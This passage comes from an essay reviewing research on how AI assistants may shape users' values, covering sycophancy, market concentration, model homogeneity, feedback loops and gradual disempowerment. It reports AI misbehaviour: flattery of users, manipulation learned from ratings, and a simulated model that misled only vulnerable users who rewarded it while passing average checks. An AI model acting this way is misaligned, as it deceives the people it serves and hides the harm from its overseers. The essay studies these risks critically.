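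Neither switch affected which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that such identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. The study also doesn't show steering in Carroll's sense. Engagement and conservative opinion rose together, but steering would require that the algorithm promoted those posts because the change in opinion later made people use X more. Researchers could test for this directly by training one recommender on reactions within a day and another on reactions over several months, then comparing what the two groups of users like once both groups are on the same neutral feed. None of the studies described here has done this with real people.

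### Newspapers, churches and cigarettes

Defenders of continuity can accept all of this and still say that it describes ordinary culture. Much of the influence on what people want is deliberate. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that schools try to instil fairness and tolerance, and that health campaigns try to change people's desire to smoke. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, list advertising, political campaigning, therapy, education and government nudging among the fields that already make use of people's openness to influence.

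Ordinary culture also rewards influence that nobody planned. Imagine a newspaper that sells more copies whenever it leads with a violent crime. The editor prints more crime, his readers grow anxious, and they buy the paper to find out whether they are safe. He may believe he is only giving people what they want. Or imagine a town with ten churches, which grow if the preaching holds their members and close if it doesn't. After a century, the surviving style of preaching will be good at holding people, even if no minister set out to make it so, because the churches were selected by results, as AI models are in training.

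Cigarettes are the clearest case. Most people dislike their first one, but smoking then creates a craving that the seller can satisfy twenty times a day. The tobacco industry therefore profits from customers its product has changed. Ruth's numbers fit a smoker's first month quite well, so the mechanism can't be new to AI, though the precedent is not reassuring.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that the simplest way for a language model to become manipulative is to imitate the manipulation in its training data, which includes novels. Some manipulation that looks like the result of optimization may therefore just be copied from ordinary culture.

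Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery had much the same effect whether people thought it came from an AI or a person. In another experiment, 801 people read replies written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. The label did not significantly change how much flattery affected people's sense of being right or their willingness to make amends.

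### Measuring one person at a time

Critics can answer that the newspaper editor works with much cruder measurements. He knows how many copies a front page sold, but not which readers it frightened, and he can't print a different page for them. A thumbs-up in a chatbot rates one reply to one person. Salesmen and telephone psychics also watch how individual customers react, but they can't combine what they learn from millions of people.

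To mislead its most gullible readers, a newspaper would have to print the lie for everyone, and somebody would object. In Williams's simulation, the trained model misled only the people who rewarded it, so a check on its average behaviour found nothing wrong. The experiment set the share of vulnerable users at 2%, which is not an estimate of how many such people exist. If the same share of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users were equally vulnerable, that would be 24 million people. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are safer in this respect, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply.

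Measuring individuals differs in degree from the psychic's cruder measurement, but it makes it possible for harm to a few people to help raise the overall score while the average stays respectable. It also makes the difference easier to test, because researchers with access to a provider's records could look for groups of users whom an assistant treats unlike everyone else and check whether those groups give it unusually high ratings.

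### Fast feedback and slow harm

OpenAI took about two days to roll out its flattering update to ChatGPT's users, and it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year. The Chinese ministry needed a new school year to change what one year group read, and the ten churches needed a century.

Speed can also protect people. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday after the release. On the Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. No ministry could end a textbook's influence so quickly. But flattery is easy to notice, and people complained within days. They might not complain about a slow drift towards ambition, and restoring the old model wouldn't bring back users' old priorities, just as X's users kept following the activists.

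The timing of the feedback probably matters more than the speed of the updates. A user rates a reply within seconds, but a change in her values may take months to appear and years to regret, so training on immediate ratings misses slow harm. Cultural selection responds to some slow harm, because a religious movement that ruins its followers' lives will often lose them or their children, though it can respond very badly, as it did with tobacco.

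*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to resent. But by Carroll's theorem, a longer horizon also makes it worthwhile to change people in ways they will later be pleased with, as with the converted Bob, who would give excellent long-term ratings.

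### An effect that nobody chose

Lewis's Conditioners decided what sort of people to produce, but nobody at OpenAI decided to make users angrier or more impulsive, and the company's written guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy. Hausman and Welch object to deliberate influence, so their objection applies less to an unintended effect of training than to a sermon, which is meant to influence people.

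Ordinary culture also shapes people without anyone choosing the result. Nobody decided, for example, that British people should apologize when a stranger steps on their foot. Such customs arise from millions of small reactions, and people rarely feel wronged by them.

An AI system is different because somebody did choose the measure. OpenAI chose and weighted the reward signals, saw the trial results and released the update despite the testers' doubts. Its position is similar to that of a factory owner who accidentally poisons a river. He didn't want to kill the fish, but he ran the process, could have tested the water, and is responsible for what he does once he knows. OpenAI accepted responsibility for interpreting users' feedback correctly and said it would test for sycophancy before future releases. Such a test can look for flattery in the assistant's replies, but the company would also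 have to follow users to find out whether the assistant was changing what they care about.

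## Does concentration in a few providers make the difference?

Critics who worry about concentration think AI differs from ordinary culture because so many people depend on a few companies. An OpenAI update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached all of its users, while a telephone psychic who starts flattering people more affects only his own customers.

Concentration can mean that a few companies serve most users, that different companies' assistants behave alike, or that one decision can change overnight what millions of people hear. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a country's only two newspapers may disagree about everything, while ten thousand village priests may all teach from one catechism.

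### How few companies?

ChatGPT received 56.4% of visits to AI assistants' websites in September 2026, according to the analytics firm Similarweb (Infobae, *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados*, 2026). Comscore instead uses a panel of volunteers to estimate the prompts people type (Digiday, *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*, 2026), and Sensor Tower estimates monthly users (Tech Newsday, *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*, 2026).

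| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visits, September 2026 (Infobae) | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% |
| Prompts, June 2026 (Digiday) | 50% | 30% | 11% |
| Monthly users, end of May 2026 (Tech Newsday) | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. Similarweb's figures give a score of about 3,900. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, any market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A market split equally among about 2.6 companies would have the same score. The market was even more concentrated in October 2025, when ChatGPT had 71.8% of visits and the equivalent number was about 1.9 companies.

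These counts miss much of the AI use inside other products. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's market share decline marks AI's shift from models to distribution* points out that Google has put Gemini into Search, Gmail and Android, and that Meta has put its assistant into Facebook and Instagram. Digiday reports that 39.4% of desktop Google searches produced an AI-written summary in June 2026, up from 25.8% in July 2025. Many people therefore get answers from Google's AI without choosing an assistant. Counting brands can also make the market look more varied than it is. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, has run largely on OpenAI's models.

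### Time is a river

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) is the best-known evidence that different companies' models behave alike. It asked 25 models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. To calculate similarity, researchers convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how closely two lists match.

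Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, put a similar request to 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the other images were quite varied and included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Their more serious objection is that any two answers to the same question resemble each other, even if they express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the level of similarity that the original paper treated as convergence. The original paper's own pairs passed it two to three times as often, so this objection doesn't explain all of the similarity. But without a human comparison, nobody could tell whether models' answers were more alike than people's.

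Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, made that comparison with 23 models and 390 prompts in 13 languages. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, answers from different people scored 0.657, answers from different models scored 0.750, and repeated answers from the same model scored 0.857. Switching models recovers about half of the variety that a user loses by asking one model instead of several people. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than the models'. The study has two weaknesses. It tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models' answers were also about four times as long as the people's, and Davey and colleagues report checking the effect of length only for repeated answers from one model.

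In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, five American and five Chinese, multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit. Each option expressed a different one of Schwartz's ten values, so a model's choices formed a profile of its values. The profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher. Among 47 Americans who answered some of the same questions, the correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

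Part of that contrast comes from the design. Each person answered about a hundred questions and most models answered many thousands, so the human profiles contain far more chance variation. The average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile. By this measure the models have roughly the average person's outlook, and the worry is that everybody gets advice based on that same outlook.

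*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It compared 106 models with 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, and most models were further from their closest country than the two most different countries were from each other. But the studies measured different things, because a correlation compares the order of priorities, while Zhang's distance measure also counts how strongly a model endorses them. Huang and colleagues found that models give higher scores than people do. Schwartz considers the order of priorities more important than their strength. Zhang and colleagues agree with Huang that the models cluster tightly.

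None of this shows how the models affect their users. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant differences overall in how six companies' models changed people's opinions, although participants liked some of the models much more than others. Similarly, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted Rahman's participants towards personal success. That shift is odd, because the models Huang tested gave low priority to power and achievement when they answered Schwartz's questionnaire. A model's own answers may therefore be a poor guide to how it influences its users.

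### Do users become more alike?

Most of the evidence on users concerns writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a study in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4's essays did. In another study, readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative, but those stories were more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites Sourati and colleagues, who analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models made style more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

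How people use AI makes a difference. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups wrote metaphors with different kinds of help. Their metaphors became more alike mainly when AI supplied the ideas, and varied groups kept their advantage when people still came up with the ideas themselves. If the same is true of values, AI is probably less likely to make people's values alike when they ask it to polish a letter to an estranged brother than when they ask it whether to write one at all.

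There is much less evidence that values are becoming uniform. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno note that words language models favour have spread to podcasts. Some people therefore seem to have picked up habits of speech from the models. But people who all say "delve" can still disagree about what they owe their parents, and the rankings of values in Rahman's experiment did not become detectably more alike. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that whether similar advice leads to similar decisions depends partly on how varied people's questions are and how readily they act on the answers.

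### What one instruction did to Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI built its assistant, Grok, into the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorized change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July, after xAI changed the instructions, partly to make Grok less cautious about causing offence, Grok posted praise of Hitler. The company apologized and withdrew the changes.

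These episodes are good evidence that one decision can change an assistant's views overnight, without anyone having to print a textbook or train a preacher. The changes were so crude that users noticed within hours, but users might not notice a slow drift towards ambition. Nobody has shown that either episode changed the values of the people who read Grok's posts.

Governments can intervene too. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order doesn't regulate what companies offer the public, but a company that wants government contracts might apply the same standards to its public model to avoid maintaining two versions.

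China's rules are more direct. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to ensure that its output upholds "core socialist values". Those whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. Chinese assistants therefore avoid subjects such as the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Yet the five Chinese models in Huang's study made almost the same choices in everyday dilemmas as the American ones. A government seems able to control what assistants tell people about politics without much affecting their advice on such dilemmas.

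### What the providers' rules promise

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose assistants receive about two thirds of the website visits, both publish rules on influencing users. The first version of OpenAI's rules, the 2024 Model Spec, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a later version, under which models should help users make their own decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". That version also prohibits steering by selective emphasis and bars developers who build on OpenAI's models from secretly pushing an agenda while claiming neutrality, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. Users and developers can override many of the other guidelines. OpenAI has called a model's defaults "powerful" and collected the views of more than 1,000 people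 worldwide before revising some of them.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) permits Claude to try to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses, and by default it should not share its opinions on contested political topics such as abortion. Anthropic's reason is that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views "could have an outsized effect on society", and the company wants to avoid a "homogenization of views". A critic of the continuity view could make the same argument.

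These are sensible rules, but they mostly concern deliberate steering and people's beliefs. An assistant that made its users a little more ambitious, without anyone intending it, might not break any of them. The companies interpret the rules themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic also has more specific guidelines, some of which it uses mainly in training and doesn't publish widely. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that the constitution reveals little about those guidelines or about its own role in training. He adds that it doesn't address what Claude should do if loyalty to Anthropic conflicts with keeping the public's trust.

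### A formula with an AI source

Bisin and Verdier's formula for how children acquire a trait can be extended to show how much an assistant's lean might matter. The extension below is only an illustration and does not come from their work.

As in the original, a share q of the population has the trait, and parents of both types pass on their own trait with probability d. A child who doesn't take after the parent now learns from an AI source with probability m, and from a randomly chosen person the rest of the time. The AI source presents the trait in a share a of its output. Outside the home, a child therefore picks up the trait with probability ma + (1 − m)q, and its share in the next generation is

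dq + (1 − d)[ma + (1 − m)q] = q + (1 − d)m(a − q).

Suppose d is 0.4, m is 0.3, 20% of people have the trait, and it makes up 70% of the AI's output. The share of people with the trait then rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29. If nothing else changes, it keeps rising towards 70% and gets about halfway there in three or four generations. If all parents were more successful, the share would rise more slowly but end at the same point. In the version where parents try harder when they are outnumbered, with V at 0.5, the share would end near 60%.

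The pull vanishes if a equals q, meaning the AI presents the trait as often as it occurs in the population. An assistant that gives everyone the most popular answer presents that answer more often than it occurs in the population, so minorities shrink, as in the earlier example of assistants that all favour the majority.

Nothing in the formula is specific to AI. A fixed school curriculum that presents the trait 70% of the time, and provides the same share of outside influence, has the same effect. The formula also doesn't include the number of providers. If there are several, *a* is their average weighted by use, so ten companies whose assistants present the trait equally often have the same combined effect as one.

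Concentration makes a difference when one company changes course. Suppose every assistant shows the trait in 20% of its output, matching the population, until one company raises its assistant's rate to 70%. If that company has 56.4% of all use, which is ChatGPT's share of website visits, the trait reaches 25% of the next generation. If it is one of ten equal companies, the trait reaches just under 21%. The real size of both effects depends on m, which nobody has measured.

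### Sermons, textbooks and the BBC

After a rebellion in the north of England in 1569, Elizabeth I's government issued a new sermon against disobedience for the clergy to read aloud in parish churches. People who stayed away on Sundays faced fines. So nearly all the country's preachers worked for one employer and read out the same words, and the government had changed those words with a single decision in London.

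Later precedents include the Chinese ministry, which replaced the country's politics textbooks, and the BBC, which had a legal monopoly of British television until 1955. John Reith, the BBC's first director-general, credited "the brute force of monopoly" with its high standards. In one respect these institutions had more power than any AI provider, since no law requires anyone to use ChatGPT. Defenders of continuity are right that concentrated influence is old, although the ministry needed a school year to make a change of the kind xAI made in an afternoon.

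But societies limited those powers. The First Amendment forbids the US Congress to establish a church. Parliament opened public office in Britain to Protestant dissenters in 1828 and to Catholics in 1829. In 1925 the US Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that would have forced nearly all children into state schools, and in 1943 it ruled that schools could not compel pupils to salute the flag. Parents in England may withdraw their children from religious education, and English law forbids state schools to promote partisan political views. German media law has long presumed that a television company has too much power over public opinion once its channels reach 30% of the audience. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2014 that politicians and officials may hold no more than a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a public broadcaster.

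This history weakens the continuity view's second premise, that people accept most outside influence. They accepted churches, schools and broadcasters partly because those institutions had limits. For the same reason, saying that AI's influence is nothing new is a poor argument against limiting it. Someone who thinks an assistant is just like a national broadcaster has a reason to want similar rules for it.

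The old limits addressed different kinds of concentration. The German audience threshold limits size. ChatGPT's share of visits to AI assistants would put it far above that threshold, although this is not a share of everything people watch and read. The English rule on partisan teaching restricts content, and the ZDF decision concerns who can give orders. A comparable rule for AI might require providers to announce any change in how an assistant handles moral or political questions and to let outsiders inspect it.

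Rules about content are the riskiest to copy because whoever enforces neutrality has to decide what is neutral. Both the American order and the Chinese measures give that decision to a government. By contrast, a rule that stops an owner or a minister from secretly rewriting an assistant's instructions doesn't require anyone to decide which values are right.

### Switching and downloading

Competition has already reduced ChatGPT's lead. Its share of website visits has fallen. Its share of app use also fell, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to data from Apptopia in Fortune (2026). Anyone disgusted by Grok's posts could switch to another assistant the same day, whereas an Elizabethan parishioner had no other church to attend.

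However, people switch only if they notice something wrong, and how much they gain depends on how different the alternatives are. In Davey and colleagues' study, a different model restored only about half of the missing variety, and in Huang's study it would have restored almost none. Competition may even make assistants more alike, since companies are trying to please the same people, who tend to like flattery.

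Open-weight models protect better against sudden changes in an assistant's answers, because the company that releases one can't alter the copies people have already downloaded. A religious community could also train its own copy further on its own texts and give its teenagers an assistant that takes fasting seriously.

The models companies have released so far show only some of this variety. The four open-weight models among Huang's ten made the same choices as the other six. Zhang and colleagues found that open models were somewhat more scattered than closed ones, but scatter isn't always good. Some of the smallest models in Davey's study seemed varied because they produced incoherent text in languages they handled badly.

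Users can also get more varied answers from the assistant they already have. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. Zhang and colleagues report that instructions can shift some of a model's value leanings, while others change only with further training. A user can ask how a Confucian or a Benedictine would see a problem, but has to think of asking.

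It is hard to say how many people these counterforces reach. DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, had 3.4% of website visits in September 2026. Infobae points out that this figure leaves out everyone who uses a DeepSeek model outside the company's own site.

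## Can people still correct values that AI has helped to shape?

Being able to switch assistants helps only people who think something is wrong with the one they use. If an assistant has gradually changed what they care about, they may be satisfied with it. The same could happen to a whole society. Societies shaped by ordinary culture have also made terrible mistakes about values, and people have corrected some of them, so it matters how they did so and whether people can still use those methods once AI helps to shape their values.

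### Ideas that needed people to survive

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes three parts of this one: AI replaces human workers and decision-makers, so people no longer matter to the economy; the state becomes an efficient bureaucracy that AI runs without democratic participation; and AI-generated content transforms how culture evolves, possibly by exploiting human weaknesses.

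The cultural part treats songs, customs and creeds as things that evolve. Kulveit explains in a later essay, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, that evolution needs only variation, transmission, and some variants that do better than others. Until now ideas have needed human minds to survive, so an idea that quickly destroyed everyone who believed it died with them. Kulveit observes that the worst ideologies that lasted tended to harm groups other than their believers. Tom Davidson disagrees with much of the 2025 paper, but accepts in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that cultures have had to keep their members productive, and that this limit will disappear if AI does all the work.

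AI could take over every part of this process. Guilbeault and colleagues cite earlier research that found that recommender systems already affect whom people learn from, chatbots pass culture on, and other AI systems invent new game strategies and scientific results. If one system wrote a story, another promoted it and a third learned from it, the ideas in the story could spread with hardly any human involvement. This would remove one reason why ideas have had to be tolerable to live with in order to last, although that alone wouldn't make them harmful to people.

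*Who's in Charge?* suggests that teams of people and AI assistants will probably compete with unaided people before AI systems compete on their own. The teams may win if their work is faster or better in other ways, even if it reflects human values less well.

### What human carriers allowed

In 1856 a young Xhosa woman called Nongqawuse prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy more believable. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and historians think tens of thousands of people starved. The belief spread from person to person, without machines, and people still did not stop it in time to prevent the famine.

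But it did not last, and a critic in the discussion of Kulveit's essay points out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa. The Nazi regime ruined Germany in twelve years, though foreign armies had to end it. Some of what it taught children stayed with them for another fifty years. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids its members to have children, have lasted for more than two centuries by recruiting adults. The need for human carriers therefore limits harmful ideas only loosely. An idea can do immense harm before it destroys its believers, and it can last for generations if it gains believers faster than it loses them.

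The same critic objects that Kulveit's argument proves too much, since most ideas have never needed Xhosa believers, yet they have not evolved to destroy the Xhosa. Another participant adds that such ideas would more likely be indifferent than hostile. This is fair, but indifferent ideas can still do harm. British people held the ideas that justified taking Xhosa land, and those ideas did a great deal of damage without needing Xhosa believers or being aimed at anyone's destruction.

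A better objection, from Davidson, is that people with money will still choose what to consume, even if AI produces most of the culture. He expects the people whom AI exploits to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy those who flourish. He guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what its developers intended, is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

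This works well for harms that look bad by almost any standard. The Xhosa could recognize a famine without a theory of value. But a man who has stopped caring about his friends may look healthy and prosperous, and whether he is flourishing depends on what observers care about. A participant in the discussion of Kulveit's essay similarly argues that money offers little protection against bad ideas, because culture helps determine what people want to do with it.

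### Models that learn from people who learned from models

Assistants learn from what people write and how they rate the assistants' replies. People pick up some of what assistants tell them, and later models learn from those people. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno distinguish this loop from model collapse, in which models deteriorate because they train on text that other models wrote. A developer can reduce model collapse by keeping old human writing and filtering out machine text. But if a woman discusses duty with an assistant for two years and then writes her own essay about it, no filter can remove the assistant's influence on her opinions.

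*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel, 2025) studied model collapse by dividing a fixed set of training data among different numbers of models and training them on their own output for ten rounds. Quality fell more slowly with several models than with one. The study had no human participants, so it measured what models lose, which may differ from what their users lose.

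*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of a feedback loop between people and an AI assistant. Each user gathers evidence about an unknown quantity and also consults the assistant, which combines the beliefs of all its users. The users treat its answers as independent evidence, although those answers partly repeat their own beliefs. They therefore count their own beliefs twice and become more confident, and the assistant learns from their increased confidence.

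The outcome depends on

(number of users) × (how far the assistant trusts each user) × (how far each user trusts the assistant).

If the product is 1 or less, everybody eventually finds the truth, but if it is greater than 1, the group becomes ever more certain of something false. A microphone close to a loudspeaker behaves similarly, because each sound grows on every pass instead of dying away. With 100 users, the product reaches 1 when each side gives the other's beliefs a tenth of their claimed weight (100 × 0.1 × 0.1). Qiu and colleagues add that larger groups don't automatically exceed 1, since people give less weight to each voice in a large crowd.

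This is a threshold in the full sense, but the underlying theorem covers any group, not just people using AI. It implies that three friends who trusted one another completely would never settle on the truth. Real friends often do, presumably because they notice when somebody is repeating their own opinion back to them. A user is less likely to notice this with an assistant that has learned from millions of people. The model also assumes that there is a right answer. There may not be one to whether loyalty matters more than achievement, and the danger would then be that everyone became certain too soon.

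Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with opinions in ordinary language. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people and an authority they consulted, which knew only what the group believed. On all four topics, which included population decline and the legacy of an American judge, the group moved close to one extreme. In one run, opinions started in two opposed camps but had clustered together after 200 rounds. However, the same model played everybody, the instructions set how much people trusted the authority, and nobody received new evidence, so the simulation shows what the loop could do if little else influenced people.

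The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, using about 838,000 real conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. Variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards after each of three model updates. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

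Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know what caused the drops. The measure is also only indirectly related to values. A student who asks about both abortion and euthanasia, and later only about abortion, has narrowed his topics without necessarily changing his values.

Other experiments have found different effects from such loops. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites one in which interaction with AI amplified small biases in people's judgement. In another, groups of AI systems that revised one another's stories lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AI kept a better balance of variety and creativity. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) proposes that the loop might also make models diverge. If conservatives and liberals preferred different assistants, each assistant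 would learn from the side that used it.

### An assistant that remembers who you were

AI could also prevent values from changing when they should. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a society in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a record of its user's values and acts on it, which pulls the user back towards the recorded values. Meanwhile conditions change, as they do when a farming country industrializes, and people gradually learn which values suit the new conditions.

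In the simplest version, with one user and steady change, the user's values trail behind the best ones for the time by

(v ÷ w) × (1 + α ÷ λ).

Here v is the speed of change, w is how readily the user learns from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record. With the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), the lag is 0.08. It would be 0.04 without the assistant's pull, and 0.24 if the pull were five times the default.

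Users in the model don't notice that they have fallen behind, because they judge the assistant by how well its record matches their own values. The gap between the two is v ÷ λ, or 0.02, however far behind they both are. With the default settings, people go on using the assistant 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. When they simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions, people whose assistants pulled weakly on their values adapted quickly, while those whose assistants pulled strongly remained badly adapted and kept using them.

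The effect grows if institutions follow public opinion, because people who lag behind then hold back the institutions too. Suppose institutions respond to people's values as readily as people learn from experience. By the paper's formula, society then changes at a fraction of the speed that outside conditions would otherwise produce: half if the assistants have no pull, a third at the default pull, and a seventh if the pull is five times as strong as the default.

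These numbers illustrate the mechanism but are not estimates of its size, because nobody has measured how strongly a real assistant influences its users' values. The model is also built on the assumption that values are changing for the better. In 1933, a German might have benefited from an assistant that kept reminding him of what he believed in 1928, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that old values can protect people when a society turns against human rights. Their simulated population also has no births or deaths, although new generations have always been one of the main ways values change.

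Within the model, an assistant that updates its records slowly can hold people to what they used to think, and updating faster would reduce that danger. In Qiu's model, however, an assistant that learns more readily from its users is more likely to start a runaway loop that amplifies what they think now. Avoiding one danger may therefore increase the other.

Ammann, who proposed judging value change by how far people direct it themselves, argues that blocking a legitimate change can also wrong someone. People have often been mistaken about what matters, so they need room to discover their mistakes. She worries especially about values that somebody has written down as a target. A person reading job applications may realize halfway through that the firm needs a quality missing from its list of criteria, but an AI system that applies the list perfectly will never identify that quality. An assistant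 that recommends hobbies to suit a man's existing tastes may keep him from trying a hobby that would have changed those tastes.

### Homeschoolers in the year 3000

People might also use AI to freeze their values on purpose. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris imagines a pastor who asks an AI system how contact with AI will affect his congregation. It replies that the members will lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it, and recommends content filters, monitoring, and a curriculum that prepares children to resist doubt. Some members follow the advice and keep their faith for centuries.

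Religious parents have long tried to shield their children from outside ideas, but it was hard work and only partly successful. Somebody had to check every book, and children who grew up isolated often ended up in worse jobs. Shlegeris expects AI to write thousands of gripping novels that suit the parents' beliefs, teach advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and read every message a child receives. If nobody needs to work, isolation will no longer damage anyone's career. If people stop dying of old age, the elders who set the rules will still be there to enforce them. The outside world may also become so manipulative that parents are right to fear it.

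Shlegeris's friends tend to say that people who thought carefully would want their beliefs to follow the evidence. He doubts this, and thinks many believers would give up reflection if they were told their faith wouldn't survive it.

The Amish already live largely apart from the rest of society, and most of their children choose to join the church as adults. Few people consider this an emergency, partly because the children can leave and some do. The children in Shlegeris's congregation, however, might never encounter anything that would make them want to leave. His story depends on several large assumptions, including extremely long lives, but isolation could become easier even if those assumptions are false.

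There is also evidence that AI can loosen people's habits. Guilbeault and colleagues report that Go players made better and more original moves after AI systems had shown them new possibilities. But this may not extend to ways of living, which have no clear winner as Go does.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that culture needs stronger selection. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that market competition among AI systems will be strong enough to stop culture from drifting, and worries that people will prevent this by tying AI to present human culture. Kulveit fears something close to what Hanson hopes for. Strong selection would correct values, but towards whatever succeeds in the market, which people may have good reason to reject.

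### Safety first, values later

Some philosophers would leave the hardest questions about values until the greatest dangers have passed. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophes it could never recover from. It should then take as long as it needs to work out what future would be best, a stage he calls the Long Reflection, before trying to create that future. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), also describes a long reflection, during which people would be secure enough to debate what a good life is. Earlier generations were confident about values that now seem appalling, and ours has probably made mistakes too, so it would be reckless to rush to make any answer permanent.

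For AI, the proposal is to build systems that reliably do what people intend, then use them to help with the deeper questions. Davidson suggests a similar approach to gradual disempowerment, leaving most of the work until it has begun. He argues that because it would happen slowly, people would by then understand it much better, have powerful AI to help them, and have every incentive to stop it.

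The objection is that the later judges may have gotten their standards from the systems they are judging. Suppose that assistants spend forty years making people slightly more ambitious and slightly less attached to their families, without anyone intending it. In 2066 an assembly with members from every country considers whether this was an improvement. Its members honestly conclude that it was. But they would probably have reached the same conclusion if the change had been bad, so their approval is poor evidence that it was good.

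*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a reason to take this seriously: culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Voters can judge a bad tax by what they care about, but if what they care about has changed for the worse, they have no separate standard for judging that change. *Memetic Capture* goes too far in treating social media as proof that AI can already change a society's values in this way. The experiment on X moved opinions by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and Qiu and colleagues note that reviews of research on online echo chambers have not reached a firm conclusion.

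The scenario Davidson uses to make the threat convincing also weakens his case for waiting. In it, people come to think it is fine for AI systems to use resources for worthless purposes. They adopt beliefs that justify their behaviour, and most choose assistants that play down the risks. They would then have little wish to solve the problem, because they would no longer think there was one.

### Every generation inherits its standards

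Defenders of continuity can reply that all moral judgement is circular in this way, because people judge their upbringing by standards that come at least partly from it. They can add that inherited standards don't make judgement worthless, since societies have used them to improve. British campaigners against the slave trade, for example, appealed to a Christianity they shared with many slave traders.

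People's moral judgements would be unsteady even without AI's influence. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs over several sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to be simplifying the way they decided, while others changed their answers more or less at random. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show whether somebody has reconsidered or merely got tired. A future assembly that compared its views with ours would have the same difficulty.

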